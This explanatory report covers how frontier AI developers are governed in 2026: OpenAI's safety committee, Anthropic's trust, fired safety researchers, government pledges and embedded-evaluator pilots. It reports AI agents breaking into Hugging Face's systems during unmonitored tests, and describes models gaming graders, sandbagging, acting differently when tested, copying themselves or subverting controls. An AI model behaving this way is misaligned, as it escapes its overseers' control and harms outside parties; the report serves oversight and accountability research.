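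OpenAI's managers also paused some training and testing of a model called Astra in August, as it approached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. They restarted the largest training run on 28 August. In September the company decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The decision shows that management was willing to wait in that case, but not that the committee could have forced it to.

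A veto over releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the models. The people who could have stopped it were much lower in the company's hierarchy. On 27 June, OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched the server and resumed the tests three days later. The committee's authority covers development as well as release, so it could in principle have intervened. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier problems.

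The committee's members are part-time directors who depend on the company to tell them what is happening. Not For Private Gain found that the nonprofit had hired people to give away money but, as far as the public record shows, nobody to help the committee. It also objected that two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

OpenAI has since strengthened the committee's expertise. Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training language models, announced on 9 September that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. He was previously a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he discussed the risk of losing control of AI and wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was "currently on track to reduce this risk to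 an acceptable level". If he stays off the company's board, OpenAI will have met the condition about a second separate director some seven weeks early.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer share responsibility for approving risk reports. The company appointed Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main check on the company's founders and investors.

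Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees hold no financial stake in the company, but they control a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors. Anthropic designed the number they elect to grow to a majority of the board. For example, the trust chose Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, in 2025.

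Anthropic's trustees cannot veto an ordinary release. They can choose directors who would replace a reckless chief executive, but that takes months. They can also demand an outside review of a risk report, which informs a decision without blocking it. The trust is not publicly known to have stopped or delayed a model. OpenAI's committee has more direct power, though most of its members' fellow directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees are more independent but less involved in decisions about any particular model.

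Shareholders can also weaken the trust, because Anthropic's founding design lets a large enough majority of them change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company presented this as a failsafe for an untried arrangement, which is a fair reason to have one. But it also makes the trust dependent on the support of Anthropic's investors, and a stock market listing would change who those investors are.

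### Google, Meta and SpaceX

The other three developers have no comparable body with published powers over their models. The table compares how decisions usually proceed at all five.

| Developer | Who assesses the model | Who approves it | Who can overrule them | Who controls the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff and the Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders | The Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit |
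| Anthropic | Staff | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board | The trust and shareholders each elect directors |
| Google | Google DeepMind staff | Managers, with review by internal councils | Senior management | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through a majority of votes |
| Meta | Staff, with some outside experts | Senior managers | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, through a majority of votes |
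| SpaceX's AI division | Staff, with "risk owners" for particular dangers | Management | Elon Musk | Musk, through a majority of votes |

Google's councils include people who did not build the model, but their members work for Google. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a legal structure that would give the lab more independence, and Google turned them down in 2021. A DeepMind scientist who wants to hold back a model must therefore persuade Google, which plans to put the model into Search.

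Meta's Oversight Board, an outside appeals body that the company created, can overturn its decisions about individual posts on Facebook and Instagram, but not its decisions to release AI models. xAI, SpaceX's AI division, started as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024.

Unlike most chief executives, a founder with a majority of votes can delay a product without fearing a shareholder revolt, so founder control does not always make a company less careful. But nobody can force the founder to delay a product. The independent board committee promised in the White House accord would help at Meta and SpaceX only if the founder could not replace its members at will.

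None of the five companies has published a procedure by which an employee's objection would suspend a release. Staff who object to a release have to persuade their managers, appeal to someone more senior, or leave.

### The warnings at OpenAI

Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response. The New York Times, which saw the messages, published the story on 29 September, and Business Standard also ran it as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

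OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has dedicated internal channels for them. He acknowledged that it needed to improve faster and said it had already slowed some of its AI development, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). Employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved.

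The claim that OpenAI added no protections comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. But OpenAI's account of the attack supports their main complaint. The company has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The two employees had identified the right weakness, and their warning had reached people with the authority to fix it, who rejected the warning because of the release date.

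David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's risk framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier releases, described a similar pressure after he resigned. He wrote in The Atlantic on 3 October that the company hurried from one launch to the next without the caution he thought necessary, as the Chinese newspaper 新京报 reported in *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026). He wants AI companies to copy aviation and nuclear power, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible development, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). Such resignations attract publicity, but they also remove people who worried about safety from positions where they could see problems.

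### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). Korbak said the company told him the reason was the way he communicated with METR. He had been its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation and said that "talking to METR" was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

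Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another oversight body. They denied acting outside their jobs or leaking a story about OpenAI's research to the press. They said Korbak had followed the rules in place at the time, in an investigation for which OpenAI was still writing them. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning readable to human monitors. By their account, he kept his managers informed, had support from senior people and removed sensitive details from what he shared.

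Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it didn't. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and, the letter says, told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It gave no further details. Balesni, however, believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

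Outsiders cannot determine which side is right about the dismissals. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, and an employee who works on safety can still mishandle them. The three accounts differ enough that a single motive may not explain them all. But the central disagreement is about whether clear rules existed, and OpenAI could help resolve it by publishing the policies that applied to work with METR over the summer. The letter includes a similar request, for a plain statement of how employees may work with outside safety groups. Until staff have such a statement, cautious employees will probably tell evaluators less, whichever side is right.

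In 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned its board about weak security. He said the company objected to his sharing a document with outside researchers, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI denied that his warnings had led to his dismissal.

### Reporting channels and legal protection

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped this requirement after the terms became public. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later that year. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches, protection from retaliation,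 and a route to the board if the complaint was about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

California made part of this law with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the most serious risks when those employees report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

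The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR, so a researcher who tells METR more than the employer allows would have to rely on the employer's policies or other laws for protection. The law also does not protect everyone who might notice a problem. An engineer who maintains the test servers, for example, may have no formal responsibility for catastrophic risk and so may not be covered.

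The problem with the employee warnings the Times described was that executives heard them and carried on, not that employees faced retaliation. SB 53 does not require a company to act on a warning, but it does require the company to send its officers and directors regular summaries of reports made through the anonymous channel. At OpenAI, a concern reported that way could reach people who must ignore the release date when deciding how to respond, while an email to an executive might never reach them.

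## Pledges made to governments and how far they were kept

Few people inside a frontier developer can force its executives to hold back a model, but executives also make promises to governments, which have more influence over them. Companies gave the White House a list of commitments in July 2023, signed an agreement at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026.

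### How a pledge works

A government brings companies together to agree on a text, and the companies announce that they will follow it. Signing requires little of a company and earns it some goodwill. It may also lead lawmakers to delay a stricter law.

A company that breaks its pledge mainly risks its reputation. That risk is small unless the pledge is specific and someone outside the company has the information to check it. The government can also respond, for instance by giving its contracts to a competitor. But nothing obliges it to, and a new administration may have little interest in promises made to the old one.

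*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a voluntary measure can fail. A company may refuse to take part, sign and do nothing, do only some of what it promised, or act in ways that nobody can verify. Even a willing company may struggle to keep a promise that depends on other companies changing too. A public signature can also give the impression of serious action when the company has changed nothing.

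### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Nvidia and seven others joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. xAI, which Elon Musk announced in July 2023, is not among them.

The companies made eight commitments. On safety, they promised to red-team their models, which means having people inside and outside the company attack them to find dangerous behaviour. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and with one another. On security, they promised to protect the weights of unreleased models and to reward outsiders who reported vulnerabilities. The other four commitments concerned public trust. The companies would develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, report what their models could and could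 not do, study harms such as bias, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

The July commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any model then released, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company that had fallen behind could therefore release its best model yet without the commitments applying, as long as that model did not overtake the leaders' models. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. The commitments then covered a trailing company's best new model, but still not any weaker, cheaper model released alongside it.

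Wang and colleagues assessed whether the sixteen companies had kept their eight commitments, which they divided into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text. Two team members separately scored every company on every indicator, making 480 judgments each. They agreed on 363 of these, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. A company earned a point if its own published material, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count.

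| Company | Share of the 30 indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Meta | 67% |
| Nvidia | 50% |
| Apple (the lowest of the sixteen) | 13% |
| Average of all sixteen | 53% |

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the September signatories scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fit the commitments better. If they are right, the high scores are weak evidence that the pledge had an effect, because OpenAI and Anthropic might have done much the same without it.

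Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insiders who might steal or leak a model. The pledge was a poor fit for some companies, because Meta was giving away the weights of its main models at the time and some other signatories mostly did not develop models.

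The next weakest area was rewards for people who report vulnerabilities, where the average score was 34% and eight companies scored zero. A lack of published evidence is harder to excuse here, since people can't respond to a reward they don't know about. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

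Some of the high scores are also misleading. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, but companies that made no sound or image models passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it had worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitment was only to "protecting children", and almost any large company could probably cite something it had done towards that.

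The study counted only public evidence, although just one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company could guard its weights well, keep the details from potential thieves, and score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that for each point on weight security, at least one company had disclosed enough to earn it, so the others could probably have said more without helping anyone steal a model.

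That is a good argument for more disclosure, but the scores still don't measure conduct. Nvidia's zero does not show that its weights were unprotected, and OpenAI's points rest on its own descriptions of its practices. A journalist at MIT Technology Review gathered better evidence in 2024 by asking the first seven signatories what they had done. Six replied, and they had good reason to mention unpublished work. According to Wang and colleagues, the results were broadly similar. The journalist found progress on red-teaming and marking content, but less on sharing information and reporting to the public.

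The White House set up no way to monitor the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring companies to publish a report, about six months after signing, on what they did to meet each commitment. They also want each commitment to specify what evidence would show that a company has kept it.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain in May 2024. These commitments were easier to check than earlier pledges because each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed, and Nvidia joined later. The signatories also included companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, so the agreement covered more countries than either of the White House pledges.

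A framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable unless the company reduced them. It also had to explain how the company would keep risks below those thresholds and what it would do if a model crossed them. The company promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

The table shows what the original sixteen did. The last row lists those missing from METR's December 2025 count of twelve published policies.

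| Outcome | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before the summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| Published one by the Paris deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| Published a draft by the deadline and a final version late | xAI |
| Not in METR's count | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Nine of the sixteen therefore met the deadline. During the Paris summit, xAI published a draft that applied only to future models. It promised a final version within three months but took six. Some of the companies in the last row may have published more general AI safety documents that METR did not count, and several were not building models near the frontier.

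The publication dates of the companies' safety frameworks are the best evidence that a pledge can change what companies do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have had frameworks anyway. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 published theirs in the first days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit or as it opened. Five companies in three countries would be very unlikely to finish such documents in the same fortnight without a common deadline.

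Companies were less thorough about the frameworks' content. Three of the policies in METR's comparison have no capability thresholds, though they may define intolerable risk in some other way. But four policies, including xAI's, omit the strongest promise in the Seoul text because they set no conditions for halting development.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. This is also difficult to reconcile with its commitment in Seoul not to develop a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic could argue that it still has thresholds and still explains how it manages the risks. The Seoul agreement created no body that could rule on whether Anthropic broke its commitment.

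### How Meta's chief executive came to draft the accord

The idea for the third pledge, an industry accord, came out of a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, as Gold (2026) first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. The two sat next to each other at a White House state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in late September 2026.

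Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia about principles the executives could bring to their next meeting with President Trump. He sent a draft to other guests before a lunch at the White House on 29 September, and Huang helped gather support for it. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, sources told Politico that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. The process took about a week. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

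Meta was an odd choice to write the industry's safety standard. It had disclosed a break-in by one of its own models in August, and the Future of Life Institute had graded it below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so it had a reason to prefer a standard it could easily meet. But the accord needed signatures from executives who disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is, and a draft from Anthropic, which wants the industry to slow down, would probably have attracted fewer.

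Sundar Pichai signed the agreement for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Elon Musk for SpaceX. Nvidia was the sixth company to sign. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed in place of Sam Altman, according to *Donald Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' Agreement With Awkward Misspelling* (Martinez, 2026). Altman gave the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day.

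Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed the accord. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments and the Seoul agreement, and both develop their own AI models. The accord covers six companies, while the 2023 commitments eventually covered sixteen.

### What the accord contains

The accord commits the signatories to "four layers of controls and auditing" for their most advanced models. These are controls on the models, monitoring by an internal team, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*).

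Large companies already organise their finances in a similar way. Controls prevent abuses such as employees approving their own expenses. Internal auditors check that the controls work, an outside accounting firm checks the accounts, and a committee of independent directors receives the results. Each layer is meant to catch what the previous one missed. For example, if the controls on a model failed to keep it off the internet, the internal team should notice, and if that team missed the failure or didn't report it, the outside auditor should find it.

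Financial auditing also relies on safeguards that the accord lacks. Accountants follow published standards not written by the companies they audit, regulators inspect the auditors' work, and executives who sign false accounts can go to prison. AI has no settled standards of this kind. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity called this sort of gap a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors. The question is fair, although her firm sells AI assurance services and would benefit from stricter rules about who may provide them.

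The accord sets no penalties or timetable. Its vague reference to future "laws or regulations" leaves room for tougher rules, as Basu noted. It says little about government testing of models before release, which a June 2026 executive order had already addressed.

### Reactions to the accord

Trump praised the deal, saying "It's almost like a constitution, in a way," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. He told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" from the companies. His AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

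Two signatories were more modest about the accord. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start" and not the only thing the industry would ever do. Amodei also called it a start and warned that the technology "has very real risks" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*).

Gold and Talcott (2026) noted in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that questions about enforcement had come up before anyone outside the talks saw the text. A Newsweek commentary, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised, criticised Trump's description of the accord as "morally binding", arguing that morality is perhaps the last word people associate with American boardrooms. The criticism is a little unfair to the executives, some of whom clearly worry about what they are building. But it identifies the practical difficulty that a company can believe it is acting morally while its competitors,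 its auditors and the public all disagree.

### The dates set in December

On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-October the task force had told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The 2023 commitments had no similar body to follow them up. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, so its chairman's presence gives the task force some weight.

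The task force met all six signatories on 3 December, and the White House published a set of dates that evening. The table is based on *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company promised | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size, its powers and whom it reports to |
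| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what they may see and when they must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | What the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of directors to check that the company is following the accord | What makes the committee independent, and what it must do if it finds a breach |

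The promise about controls is the most specific. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies must announce a process for monitoring the alignment of their models in "critical areas", to make sure they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This closely matches what happened in the break-ins of 2026. To meet such a standard in June, OpenAI would have had to monitor the tests in which its agents reached the internet.

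But the minimum standards are "internal", so each company can apparently write its own. One company might require a person to watch every test of a model's hacking ability while another only requires somebody to read the logs within a month, and both would have standards in place by the end of January.

The auditor's job is similarly loosely defined. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December with a firm that has never tested an AI model, then give that firm only a narrow set of documents. The published dates don't require the company to release the auditor's findings or give them to the task force. Some signatories already let outside evaluators examine their work and will find this promise easy to keep, but it could be a real change for others.

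The last promise is the weakest, because the companies will only "aim" to hold the meeting. OpenAI already has a Safety and Security Committee that could hold it.

### The three texts compared

| | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How precise? | Eight broad promises with no dates | A document due by a set date, with a list of required contents | Four layers on one page; dates added after two months |
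| Can outsiders check? | Only where companies chose to publish evidence | Easily for publication, with difficulty for conduct | They can see the roadmap, but companies need not publish audits |
| What follows a breach? | No penalty and no monitoring | No penalty; later laws attached duties to frameworks | No penalty, though a task force follows up |

The Seoul agreement is the most precise of the pledges and has the clearest record of results. Companies were to publish a document by a set date, and anyone could check their websites to see whether they had. The accord's December dates make it somewhat easy to check too. By New Year's Day, people should be able to ask each of the six companies for the name of its auditor, and a refusal to answer would be informative. It will be much harder to find out whether an internal team has any real power.

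### The case for pledges and the case against

The main advantage of a pledge is speed. The accord went from a dinner conversation to a signed text in about a week, faster than any legislature works. A government can also revise a pledge quickly when the technology changes, which matters in a field where companies keep having to revise their own safety policies.

Voluntary measures also let companies try different methods before anyone knows which works best, and use the same approach in several countries. Wang and colleagues add that a company following a voluntary measure can pursue goals other than reducing its legal risk. A company facing a lawsuit or a fine often does the least that its lawyers consider safe and discloses as little as it can.

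Pledges can also spread good practice. Before Seoul, only a few companies had safety frameworks. By the end of 2025 twelve did, and California and the European Union could write laws about a kind of document that already existed. Requiring safety frameworks would have been much harder in 2023, when the idea was new.

Critics reply that a pledge can also delay a law. The vice president presented cooperation with the companies as an alternative to regulation, and an AI bill failed to advance in the Senate on the day of the signing. Sacks wrote as if the accord had settled the question of responsibility. A voter who heard that the companies had signed "a constitution" could reasonably think someone was enforcing it.

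Companies also tend to keep the promises that require the least effort or sacrifice. A few employees can produce a framework in a few months, and every company in the 2023 study reported what its models could do, which also helps promote them. Far fewer showed how they protected their model weights, and some frameworks set no conditions for halting development. No developer is publicly known to have stopped training or withheld a model because of a promise to a government.

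Researchers cannot yet say whether laws work better than pledges, because AI laws are nearly as new. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that little evidence exists on the strengths and weaknesses of either approach. The record so far supports using pledges for actions that a company can complete by a fixed date and that outsiders can see. It gives little reason to rely on them for decisions that would cost a company a lot of money, such as cancelling a model that its competitors are about to match.

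The external auditors could change this if they learn enough to say publicly when a company has broken a pledge. How much they can learn and publish will depend on their contracts with the companies.

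## Outside evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders examined frontier AI models long before the White House accord required external auditors. OpenAI has let other organisations test its models since GPT-4, but most of that testing took place shortly before release, on nearly finished models. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let embedded evaluators see unreleased models, training records and some staff discussions.

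### Why tests of a finished model miss risks

In a typical release test, the developer gives an evaluator a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. The evaluator runs its own tests and writes up the results. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, for example, METR estimated how long a task the model could complete without help, and the biosecurity group SecureBio tested its knowledge of virology. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), some testers received versions with fewer safeguards. Others could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and look for signs that it was underperforming on purpose.

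Such tests work fairly well for misuse, because customers will get much the same model that the evaluators examined. They reveal less about misalignment. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, explained why in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

Developers often use a model internally long before they release it. During that time, a misaligned model could set up copies of itself to run without permission inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor. Testing the model just before release would be too late to prevent either. The models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released.

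The danger also depends on the company's procedures. An evaluator who sees only the model cannot tell whether the company's monitors cover all uses of the model, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, and nobody could have discovered that by questioning the finished model.

Finally, models can often tell when someone is testing them, and may behave better as a result. Apollo and OpenAI studied this "evaluation awareness" together before the pilots began. They also found that models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over users' instructions as reinforcement learning goes on, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well, even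 if it was cheating.

An evaluator with a series of checkpoints can see when such a habit appeared, and the training records may show which tasks rewarded it. An evaluator with only the final checkpoint can learn at most that the habit exists. Talking to employees also helps, because evaluators can only request records they know about. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that staff "tell you what you're missing".

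Apollo has a stake in arguing for deeper access because it hopes to work as an embedded evaluator. But the events of 2026 support its argument, since the most serious incidents happened during testing, before release.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, as part of Dario Amodei's plan for slowing the industry. On 15 October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access".

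The team has six members. As Сизов reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic gives them laptops and office space, and they can use internal tools roughly as the company's own risk-assessment teams do. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

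METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up any right to block their publication. Anthropic keeps a contractual right to redact the public reports, but only in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

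Anthropic said it could not publish all its safety evidence, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are meant to read that evidence on the public's behalf. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

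### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four assessors and gave each a separate subject.

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to look for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the controls on it, its own alignment, or that of its successors. The team will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans two public reports.

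METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR can choose its priorities within that run, sample checkpoints, and read transcripts and monitoring records. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR and OpenAI have also reached a preliminary agreement on another assessment of the company's monitors.

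Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December assessing how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by gaming the task). Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw chains of thought.

Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training runs. It will report its findings mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work". He also pointed to a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but the work is closer to consulting than to an audit.

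The table compares the terms at the two companies.

| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company's models, safety practices and risk management | A separate subject for each assessor |
| Length | "Ongoing", in Amodei's commitment | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Systems open to view | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, but not internal Slack messages |
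| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR as colleagues | Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Redaction right | Narrow categories defined in advance | OpenAI can request removal of confidential or other non-public information |
| Veto over publication | None | Transluce has editorial control, but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
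| Payment | METR takes no money, but has received free use of models | Transluce takes no money; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators should not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it | OpenAI screens Transluce's staff; its protocols cover disclosures and cooling-off periods |
| Who can end it | Anthropic, since no law obliges it to continue | The pilots are temporary, and OpenAI decides whether to grant more access |

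The rules on conversations could matter most. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from the monitor's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing an employee's mistake as fact, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the kind of information a company would rather keep private.

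Transluce cannot publish results about models that a company uses only internally, though some of the worst risks may come from those models. It said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it would give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI foundation's board. The committee otherwise relies mainly on managers for information, so giving it these findings could be one of the pilot's most useful results, even if the public never sees them.

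Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or directly to the committee. It will report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected the conclusions.

These terms are much better than the ones OpenAI offered a year earlier. In November 2025 the company reviewed and approved assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. The sample contracts it published then defined confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract. An evaluator bound by those terms could have struggled to tell readers what it had not been allowed to see. The 2026 pilots give Apollo and Transluce an explicit right to disclose this.

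### Altman's pledge

On 12 September, soon after Anthropic made its commitment, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. The pilots seem to offer less access than that, and Transluce wrote that its own access was "not comparable" to what Altman had pledged.

Von Arx criticised the assessors' scopes as very narrow in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read staff messages on Slack. If an employee not on OpenAI's list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

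That restriction would matter less if employees felt free to speak. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers weeks earlier, and Korbak and others wrote in their open letter that former colleagues had become afraid to work as they used to. Employees may be reluctant to raise concerns in a conversation the company knows about.

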